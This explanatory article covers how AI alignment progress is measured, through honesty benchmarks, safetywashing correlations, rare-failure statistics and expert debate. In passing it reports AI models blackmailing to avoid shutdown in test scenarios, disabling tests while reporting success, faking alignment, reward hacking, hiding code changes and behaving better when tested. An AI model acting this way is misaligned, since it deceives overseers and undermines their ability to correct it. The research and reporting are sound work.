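# Measuring progress in AI alignment: why simple metrics fail and what evidence can stand in for them

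## What would a measure of alignment progress have to capture?

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. The research field of the same name now works mostly on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic then train these models further to answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks on a computer. A model that finishes half of a coding job and reports that it is half done is well aligned in that respect, unlike a model that disables the failing tests and reports success, even if the second model is the better programmer.

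Programming skill is part of capability, which is what a system can do when it tries, whatever its aims. Alignment concerns what the system tends to do with its skills. Before releasing a model, laboratories need to know whether its alignment has improved, and funders want to know whether the research they pay for is working. Neither can measure this directly, so they rely on proxies, which are quantities they can measure instead.

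### Measuring honesty with a set of questions

To measure how honest a model is, a researcher will typically write a set of questions, collect the model's answers and compute a score. A fixed question set with a scoring rule that allows comparison between models is a benchmark. Honesty is the construct, the property the researcher wants to measure, and construct validity is the extent to which the score reflects it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) traces the idea to psychology, where researchers have only noisy questionnaires to measure personality traits they can't observe. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, splits each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the task. The score can miss part of the phenomenon because the task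 doesn't capture it or because the metric doesn't.

Many tests that developers have described as honesty tests ask factual questions and count correct answers. A model that knows more will score higher on these tests without lying any less.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. Each of its 1,500 items concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The testers put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement about the fact, such as drafting a press statement. Separately, they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, the testers treat them as the model's belief. A second language model then reduces each reply to a definite claim, and a program compares the claims. If the model's statement under pressure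 differs from its belief, the item counts as a lie. Comparing the belief with the truth gives a separate accuracy score. A model that believes a wrong figure and repeats it under pressure therefore counts as inaccurate but honest.

Measuring accuracy and honesty separately mattered because a test that combined them would have counted gains in knowledge as gains in honesty. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

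Even so, the metric is debatable. The headline score is one minus the share of lies, so evading a question doesn't lower it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, lied on 26.6% of the items and so scores about 73%. Yet no model in the comparison gave an explicitly honest answer on more than 46% of them. An announcement could present either the headline score or the share of explicitly honest answers as the model's honesty.

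### One model, one method, or the whole field

"Progress in alignment" can refer to three different things, and a single score is evidence about at most one of them at a time.

Alignment progress can mean that a particular model is better aligned than its predecessor. A MASK score is direct evidence about this, within the limits just described.

Progress can also mean that a method works. Showing this requires comparing the same model with and without the method and checking how widely the benefit extends. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports such a comparison for steering, a technique that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes. The best of three variants raised the MASK honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, from 53.6% to 81.2%. The gains were largest on questions about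 well-known facts and smaller on scenarios less like those used to develop the method, such as those about statistics. The judgment of a method therefore depends on the choice of test questions in a way that the judgment of one model's score does not.

Finally, progress can mean that the field has come closer to being able to align future systems, including systems much more capable than any that exist. This is a claim about what people know how to do, not about any particular model, so no model's score measures it.

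Scores can improve in the first sense without any improvement in the third. The clearest example comes from Anthropic's work on agentic misalignment, which uses fictional scenarios where a model acting as an autonomous agent can protect itself or its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model behaved well. When those responses were carefully written, the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell from 22% to about 3%. But the training did not reduce misalignment on a separate automated assessment that probed the model in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues think this kind of training is likely to "narrowly fix the symptom", and is also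 risky because it removes a warning sign while leaving most of the problem in place.

They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. This dataset was about a tenth of the size and lowered the test score by the same amount, but this time the model also did better on the separate assessment. The test score therefore could not be used to distinguish between two models that had been trained very differently. Whatever the field learned from this episode came mostly from comparing the two datasets, not from the drop from 22% to 3%.

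Results from Anthropic's later models support this. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, where an earlier model blackmailed in up to 96% of cases. It also calls the alignment of highly intelligent models an unsolved problem and says that Anthropic's audits cannot yet rule out a model taking catastrophic action on its own initiative. A follow-up study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog tested for misbehaviour in new simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human to act on their behalf.

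Researchers find it hard to tell a patch from progress. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) presents a fictional alignment researcher, Alice, who explains her work to an outsider. She mentions reward hacking (code that earns a good grade without doing what the user wanted) and sycophancy (flattering users at the expense of the truth), which she treats as test cases for a general solution. A method that fixed only one of them would be good, she thinks, but not clearly "real" progress. She then adds that it might be, but she would have to know how the method worked. That seems right, and it makes the question hard to settle with a score alone.

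### Fields with a number they trust

Marks, who works on alignment at Anthropic, contrasts Alice's position with that of colleagues in other parts of machine learning. People who make models run faster measure throughput and delay. Those who design reinforcement-learning algorithms, which train a system by rewarding it, measure the average reward the system obtains in standard environments. Those who design model architectures measure perplexity.

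Perplexity expresses how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each word of the text (strictly, each word or fragment of a word) the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the tester notes the probability $p_i$ that it gave to the one that actually came next. Over $N$ words,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right).$$

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20. It would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

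Researchers have good reasons to trust this number. The correct answers are already in the text, so nobody has to judge the model's output. Kearns recounts that prediction improves smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation. Models that predicted text better also turned out to be better at summarising, translating and answering questions, so the proxy improved along with the abilities people wanted. Marks grants that a determined researcher could game the number, but observes that this hardly matters in practice and that architecture researchers can treat lower perplexity as their goal without much harm.

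Alignment researchers have nothing comparable. According to Marks, newcomers do not know what to work on, a few senior people's opinions steer the field, and the main feedback on a project is how well its paper is received. He proposes a numerical metric for one branch of the field, auditing models for hidden flaws.

Measures of capability fail too, so the contrast is easy to exaggerate. Through 2024 and 2025 developers widely reported their models' results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, writes a change, and passes if a set of hidden tests runs without error. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed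 each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One set of tests, for example, called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. The auditors also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, which means that the models' training data had included them. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, stopped reporting them, and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

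The successor was little better. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from later in 2026, estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the paper's estimate, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so some of the passes must have come from broken tasks. The auditors found that some tests were too lax to catch an incomplete fix, which would explain some of those passes.

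Use limits the damage a misleading capability score can do. A firm that adopts a model because of its coding score finds out within days whether the code runs. Users catch some alignment failures in the same way. OpenAI rolled back one version of its GPT-4o model for sycophancy, which was visible in ordinary conversations. But the failures that worry alignment researchers most may be rare or hidden, or may appear only once the model has abilities or opportunities it now lacks, so months of satisfied users are weak evidence about them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the company's flagship model, includes a later clarification that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

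### What a good measure would need

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected strongly to Marks's wish for a number, but both think a bad metric is worse than none. A good metric has to meet five requirements, and the honesty test shows how demanding they are.

The score has to be valid, which means it should cover the whole construct and should not rise merely because some other property has risen. MASK does well on the second requirement because it measures honesty separately from knowledge. It does not cover all of honesty, however, because by design it counts false statements and ignores lies of omission. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of tests for deception, finds that most of them check for fabrication and far fewer check for omission or for misleading by implication. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence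 of construct validity.

A measure has to be reliable, meaning that the same model should get much the same score on a second occasion or from a second grader. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with their automated pipeline on 86.4%. That is respectable, but the errors could change a ranking if they affect some models more than others. Chance also affects scores. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party presentation of figures from an Anthropic system card, gives MASK honesty rates of 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a thousand questions, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Reliability is not enough without validity because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can reproduce the same score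 every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover.

Third, a measure should be sensitive enough to show real gains. A test that every new model passes perfectly, as Claude models now pass the blackmail test, can still reveal a relapse but can no longer show improvement. The honesty test is nearing the same limit. In the same set of figures, Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, scores 95.4%, which leaves little room for higher scores.

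A measure of progress also has to resist gaming, because people will try to raise it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or systems optimise for it. Ren and colleagues keep 500 of their questions private to detect whether a model has merely learned the public ones. This would not guard against the remedy that Kutasov and colleagues tried first, which used new training scenarios that resembled the test. A private set of similar questions would have shown the same misleading improvement. Models can also recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, a problem that does not affect perplexity.

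The last requirement is that the measure apply to systems stronger than today's, and past trends are a poor guide to how those will behave. On TruthfulQA, an older test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, larger models at first did worse because they had picked up more of the misconceptions. Extending that trend would have predicted steady decline, but Ren and colleagues note that still larger models reversed it. Anthropic saw an unexpected change for the worse. Kutasov and colleagues report that its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, was enough while people mostly used the models for chat, but not once the models acted on their own with software tools. Researchers discovered both changes by testing the newer models, but a measure meant to guide work on future systems would have to give the right answer before those systems exist.

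## Why can the safety of an AI system not be measured directly?

The direct way to measure a product's safety is to run it under the conditions it will meet in use and count its failures. This works for AI systems when the failures are common and mild. A developer can check a few thousand conversations to find out how often a chatbot gets dates wrong, but this method does not work when failures are rare.

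### How little a clean test shows

Suppose a developer runs a model $n$ times and sees no serious failure. If each run has the same unknown probability $p$ of failing, independently of the others, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. A high $p$ would make a clean result unlikely, so the developer can rule out every value of $p$ that would have produced one less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

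$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model 10 million times, the perfect test result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 3,000 failures. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses, the developer would need 30 million clean runs. A single failure during testing would raise the bound to about $4.7/n$ and the number of runs needed to about 47 million.

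According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

Engineers had already met the same problem with driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. Even in this best case, a test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need twelve and a half years. If the cars killed people at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving and about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are about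 seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to learn something about them. Kalra and Paddock conclude that safety becomes harder to measure as the cars get safer.

A decade later, in March 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered over 220 million miles. According to Quartz (2026), they had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. That is good evidence about serious crashes, but it is weaker for deaths alone. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.4 per 100 million miles, still above the national figure for human drivers. The miles also come from cars already in service, whereas Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what a developer could show beforehand. Society can tolerate learning about cars this way because testing can continue after one bad crash.

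Aircraft software has to meet a far stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a program that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would have to run for more than a million years before testers could expect to see one failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would still need 114 years.

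Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also looked at ways to shorten the wait. One was to extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

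The reliability of redundant software can't be calculated by assuming that its versions fail independently. In this approach, several teams write the program separately, and the versions vote on each output. If each of three versions failed once in a million executions, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. One reason is that some inputs are hard to handle correctly, whoever writes the code. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards around an AI model relies on the same assumption of independence.

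Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a reasonable person should believe after a long run without failure. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing will run for another $t$ hours with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

If a program runs for a thousand hours without failing, that test alone justifies a 50% chance that it will run for another thousand without failing, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will run for another million. Anyone who is confident of a million hours after such a test must have been nearly that confident before it. Most of that confidence therefore comes from something other than the test, such as trust in the program's developers or their methods.

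Industries have found ways to cope with this problem. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which in practice meant adding separate protection. Civil airliner certifiers set no numerical requirement for software errors and judged the development process instead. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever set a fixed limit on what testing can show. They also note that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt had become whether the test set-up, and the rule for deciding which outputs were correct, could be trusted.

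AI developers are in a similar position. They can run a language model far more often than anyone can fly an aeroplane. Even when that gives them enough runs, they still need test prompts that resemble the ones the model will receive in use, and a reliable way to recognise a failure among millions of outputs.

### When deployment differs from the test

The $3/n$ bound holds only if the test runs are random draws from the mix of situations that the model will meet after release. Suppose instead that a fraction $q$ of real uses are of a kind that the test left out. The test provides no information about those uses, so the failure rate there could be anything up to 100%, and the bound on the overall rate becomes

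$$(1-q)\,\frac{3}{n} + q.$$

With 10,000 clean runs and $q$ at 1%, the bound rises from 0.03% to about 1.03%. In 10 million uses, that allows about 103,000 failures instead of 3,000. Repeating the same test a million times would barely lower the bound, because $q$ does not shrink as $n$ grows. Few people would expect a model to fail every time it meets something unfamiliar, and a developer may have good grounds for assuming a much lower rate, but that assumption needs evidence other than the count of clean runs.

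Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system was much more reliable at some sites than at others, and nobody knew how to describe the environments well enough to convert a reliability figure from one site to another. The safety of Waymo's cars also varies by location. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study covering about 50 million driverless miles, reports that the cars' crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Testing only in Phoenix would therefore have overstated the cars' advantage over human drivers in San Francisco.

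The situations in which a language model is used also keep changing. Users invent new tasks, attackers search for prompts that get past the safeguards, and developers connect the model to new tools. If a model recognised tests and behaved better in them, its test results would be even less representative of its behaviour in use.

The assumption of independence is just as easy to violate. If a tester generates 10,000 prompts from one template, a model that handles the template safely will pass nearly all of them, so the test may be closer to a few dozen independent trials. The correct $n$ for the formula can therefore be far smaller than the number of runs.

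### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Counting clean runs discards information, because a model that refused a harmful request may have been extremely unlikely to comply or may have come close to complying. For each test query, Jones and colleagues therefore estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that a new response would show the unwanted behaviour. They do this by sampling many responses or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. A query that the model has refused every time so far may still have an elicitation probability of one in ten thousand.

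If 100,000 queries each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one such response is 63%. Larger samples also contain queries that are more likely to produce harmful responses. With 1,000 test queries, a tester can see how quickly the worst cases get worse as the sample grows by comparing the risk level exceeded by one query in a hundred with the level exceeded by one in a thousand. Jones and colleagues extrapolate that growth to larger, untested samples.

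To do this they convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record floods and other outliers, gives some reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If $Q(n)$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

$$Q(n) \approx \alpha \log n + \beta.$$

They fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

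To check the method, they had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to extract instructions for making it. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the true value. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

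In another experiment, closer to alignment, the team gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, many system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to set a model up as, say, a sales or medical assistant. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The team forecast the highest probability, across prompts, that the model would choose that option, and the forecast was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no prompt in the test sample had made the bad option more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most needed. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

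Forecasting is clearly better than counting failures because it can warn a developer of a failure that no test run has shown. However, the team checked forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test sample, and going from a thousand queries to a billion takes six. Each forecast also extends a line fitted to only ten points, so it depends on which queries happened to be sampled.

The larger restriction is that Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, and they leave changes in the mix to later work. Their forecasts therefore do not address the $q$ in the bound above. The tester also has to name the behaviour in advance, and the behaviour has to leave some trace in the test. If a model would misbehave only once it had real control of a company's servers, its elicitation probability could be close to zero on every test query, and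 the forecast would then show negligible risk.

### Failures that nobody can safely provoke

Car makers crash cars into walls with dummies in the seats, so they can measure safety without waiting for crashes on the road. AI developers can do the same with failures whose effects stay inside the test. For example, they can ask a model for forbidden instructions, or give it a chance to blackmail a fictional engineer. But they cannot give a system real control of a power grid to find out whether the system would abuse it, because if it did, the test would cause a real disaster. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why alignment researchers have to work with proxies.

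To remove the danger, testers simulate the grid or disconnect the system from the real one. This works well for flight software, because a program that receives realistic sensor readings computes the same outputs on the ground as in the air. With an AI system, testers need to know what it does when it has a real opportunity to cause harm, and the test removes that opportunity. A simulation can still reveal a bad tendency, as the blackmail tests did. A clean result is harder to interpret, since the system may have behaved well because the simulation lacked whatever would have triggered harmful behaviour.

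### When success means that nothing happens

Successful alignment work prevents disasters, but a year without a disaster does not show that the work succeeded. The models may be well aligned, they may be misaligned but too weak to do much damage, or they may have had no opportunity to do any.

Bayes' rule shows how much a quiet year is worth. To update the odds that a model is aligned, one multiplies them by

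$$\frac{P(\text{quiet year} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{quiet year} \mid \text{misaligned})}.$$

Suppose an aligned model would certainly cause no catastrophe in a given year, and a misaligned but weak one would have a 98% chance of causing none. A year without catastrophe is then 1.02 times as likely if the model is aligned, which should raise confidence in its alignment from 50% to about 50.5%. If the misaligned model were powerful enough that its chance of causing no catastrophe was only 20%, the ratio would be 5 and confidence should rise from 50% to about 83%. A year without catastrophe is therefore the strongest evidence of alignment when a misaligned model would be most dangerous.

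A system with a long record of reliability can also fail suddenly. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly stayed within their limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

Even if funders knew that the world had become safer, they could not easily tell which research had made the difference. Doctors find out what a drug does by giving it to one group of patients and withholding it from another. A laboratory can measure how a training method affects a test score in the same way, but nobody can run such a comparison on whether a catastrophe happens, because there is only one history to observe. A company's released model also reflects changes to its training data, filters, monitoring and access rules made at about the same time. A paper may matter mainly because another group built on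 it, or because it persuaded a company to delay a release.

Software engineers had an easier version of this problem, because they had many products in service and plenty of failures to count, but they still made little progress. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that after twenty years there was little hard evidence that the recommended engineering practices made software more dependable. For instance, nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program turned out to be false.

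### Learning from weaker systems

The systems that people most want to know about do not exist yet, so any evidence about them has to come from weaker ones. A laboratory might argue that its methods have worked on every model so far. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded in all of $n$ attempts and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in ten attempts, the chance of failure on the next is one in twelve. They thought even this estimate was probably optimistic, because it assumes that the next product is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

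Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the decisive system will differ in kind from earlier ones. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that developers will eventually run, for the first time, a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. Alignment methods developed on weaker systems in safe conditions will have to work on that first attempt, because failure would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky expects many of the problems to appear only then. A weak model has no realistic chance of overpowering its operators, so nobody can observe what it would do if it had one. Researchers can stage a mock version and train the model to behave well in it, but he expects the effect to be shallow and not to hold in a much more intelligent system. He also thinks that capabilities may grow quickly, and that many things that were true of earlier systems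 could then stop being true at around the same time.

Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that alignment has to work on the first attempt that really counts, but rejects the claim that researchers can learn little before then. He says they can build small-scale versions of alignment failures and try to fix them, and can test their tools for understanding a model's internal workings against standards the tools don't yet meet. He also expects AI systems to become useful for alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. But he says nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it builds the next system, and it is unclear which small-scale failures are the right ones to study. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific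 problem only somewhat harder.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether dangerous behaviour has recognisable earlier forms, and whether a fix that works on the early form also works on the later one. Anthropic's chat-based safety training failed in tool-using models, which is the kind of failure Yudkowsky predicts, but Anthropic found it in tests and improved its training in response, as Christiano would expect. The episode cannot show whether Anthropic would also find and respond to a failure that is harder to see.

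Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, addresses that gap in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current models fairly well aligned, then goes through the original reasons for expecting alignment to be hard and asks whether developers have encountered each one yet.

One reason was that people would have to supervise systems more intelligent than themselves and would be unable to tell whether the work was good. Hubinger thinks developers have not reached this point. Reviewers sometimes want another model's help with the records of what a model did, but only because the records are long, and they can still understand the content.

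Another reason safety is hard to measure directly is that a model might behave well in training for the wrong reasons and then behave badly elsewhere. Hubinger thinks developers have so far met only an easy form of this problem. Models have pretended to share their trainers' aims, and some that learned to cheat on their training tasks went on to misbehave more widely. In each case the model either wrote out its bad reasoning where researchers could read it or showed its misalignment in invented scenarios, so researchers could check whether a fix had worked. Hubinger expects more capable models to be better at concealing misalignment.

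Weaker systems have provided some reassuring evidence. In early 2024, Hubinger estimated a 5–10% chance of catastrophe from models that became misaligned just by learning to predict text. Models have grown much larger since then without this happening, and he has lowered his estimate to 1–5%. This is the kind of feedback Christiano describes, although it concerns a danger Hubinger already thought fairly unlikely.

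The danger Hubinger rated highest, at 20–25%, comes from using rewards to train models on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. Acquiring resources and influence helps with nearly any such task, so the training would favour models that pursue them. It would also favour models with stable long-term goals. A model with such goals has a motive to appear aligned so that its trainers leave those goals alone. Once it appears aligned, rewarding good results no longer corrects its goals. Hubinger wrote in late 2025 that developers had done too little of this training for anyone to have encountered the problem, though this may soon be out of date.

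If Hubinger is right, the good record of current models mostly shows that people fixed the faults they could see. It is some evidence about similar faults in the next generation, but much weaker evidence about hidden ones. He proposes deliberately creating the long-horizon problem in model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw, so that they can test remedies while they can still check whether the remedies worked.

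## What do AI safety benchmarks measure?

Developers can't measure safety directly, so they report scores on safety benchmarks. There are hundreds of these, covering honesty, bias, refusal of harmful requests and many other properties. Many of the scores may reflect capability rather than safety, because more capable models do better on almost any test.

### Separating safety from capability

A developer that trains a larger model and changes nothing else will see many of its scores rise. If some of those scores are labeled "safety", the developer can announce a safer model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) give that name to the practice of presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. The team, which included some of the researchers who later built the MASK honesty test, wanted to know which benchmarks make this possible.

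They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and general knowledge. They arranged the scores in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test would count for more just because its scores were more spread out.

Next they reduced each row to a single number with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weights $w_j$ (with squares adding up to 1) that make the weighted sum of the scores differ as much as possible from model to model. If $B_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on test $j$, then

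$$\text{capability score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}.$$

Models that did well on one test usually did well on the others, so the result works much like an average. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the matrix. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the larger models, scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Finally, the team ran the models on each safety benchmark, arranged the scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation with the capability score. This correlation depends only on the order of the models. Ren and colleagues write it as a percentage, where 100% means both scores rank the models in the same order, 0% means the rankings are unrelated, and −100% means one ranking is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The team called anything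 under 40% low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving helpful replies, as graded by another model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
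| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Refusing harmful requests that an attacker has disguised | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Playing adventure games without seeking power or doing harm | −46.1% to −53.0% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
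| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. They include MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which researchers often used to measure alignment because they reflect what people prefer. People prefer competent answers, so a more capable model scores higher even if it is no better aligned. They also include GPQA and QuALITY, which count as safety benchmarks because researchers use them to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems with more knowledge than their supervisors.

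The negative correlations show that some kinds of behaviour got worse as models became more capable. For instance, larger chat models flattered their users more. Of the two tests of machine ethics, scores on ETHICS, which tests knowledge of what is right, improved with capability, but scores on MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether a model acts on that knowledge in a game, did not. This fits the distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do, but Ren and colleagues warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring. They found that plausible arguments about which benchmarks would track capability were often wrong, and they conclude that measurement should come before theory in choosing research topics, a position that is still debated.

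### What the correlations can show

A property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability. If a more capable model repeats fewer medical myths, its users are safer in that respect. But Ren and colleagues argue that when a score rises with capability anyway, a higher score is poor evidence that safety research has worked, and that researchers may do more good by working on problems that larger models won't solve.

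That advice assumes that the trend will continue and that the benchmark covers the whole property. The trend on TruthfulQA has already reversed once. Coverage is the bigger worry, because a test can miss flaws that its judges can't see. Chatbot Arena voters, for example, reward answers that look good to them, including answers with hidden flaws. Even if scores on such a test correlate strongly with capability, greater capability may not reduce those flaws.

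The correlations were calculated across different models, so they are little help in judging an experiment that tests one model with and without a safety method. Researchers could agree to use a benchmark only for such experiments, but Ren and colleagues doubt that the agreement would last. They point to research on how well image recognition copes with damaged pictures, where researchers had proposed metrics that controlled for capability but later papers gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues prefer metrics that exclude capability by design.

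Their clearest example is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model gives some of its answers with confidence $c$, and a share $P(c)$ of those answers is right. A common metric, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It splits into two parts, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all answers:

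$$\text{Brier score} = \mathbb{E}\big[(P(c)-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[P(c)\,(1-P(c))\big].$$

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each. But the second part is 0.24 for the less accurate model and 0.09 for the more accurate one. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the square root of the first part alone had a 20.1% correlation. Two papers could therefore test the same models and disagree about whether bigger models are better calibrated, only because they used different formulas.

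The capability score may itself be a proxy for model size. Kearns argues that this tends to be true of the first principal component of language-model benchmark scores. Ren and colleagues' data fit this argument, since the capability score had a 96.5% correlation with the amount of computation used in training among 27 base models (models without chat training). A safety benchmark could therefore correlate with the capability score because both rise with model size, even if they measure different things, just as children with bigger feet know more words because they are older. A high correlation is enough to show that a developer can raise a safety score by building a larger model, but not that the benchmark measures only capability.

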